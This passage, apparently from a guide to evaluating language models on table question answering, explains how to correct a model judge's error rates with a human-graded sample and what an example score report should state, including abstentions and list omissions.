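For GPT-5.4's labels on the Mistral answers, *f* is 40/147 = 27% and *m* is 17/153 = 11%. The measured rate of 58.7% becomes (0.587 − 0.272) / (1 − 0.272 − 0.111) = 51%, which matches the human rate, as it must when the human sample is the whole set. But a judge's error rates depend on which model's answers it grades. On the Llama answers, *f* and *m* were 12% and 10%. Using those figures for Mistral would give 60%, which is further from the human rate than the uncorrected 58.7%. The human sample therefore has to include answers from every model in the comparison.

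### What to report with a score

A useful score report can be short. This one is for an invented model and test:

*The model answered 400 questions about tables published after its training data ended. It received each table as Markdown, had no tools, and answered each question five times. On the 360 questions that the tables settle, 81% of its answers were right, 13% were wrong and 6% were "I don't know". It was right all five times on 70% of those questions. On the 40 questions that the tables don't settle, it declined to answer 60% of the time. When the answer was a list, it left out 9% of the items, and 3% of the items it named were wrong. A model judge that could see the tables graded the answers, and agreed with people on 96 of 100.*

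The report has to state the format and tools because changing them can make the same model do much better or worse, especially on long tables. Separate figures for wrong answers and "I don't know" let readers apply their own penalty. A reader who gives one point for a right answer and takes away three for a wrong one would give this model 81 − 3 × 13 = 42 points per 100 questions that the tables answer.

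The 9% omission rate should come with the share of lists that were complete. If every list has ten items, this rate could mean that nine lists in ten lack one item each, or that nine lists in a hundred are empty and the rest are complete. A user would notice an empty list at once but could easily overlook a single missing item.
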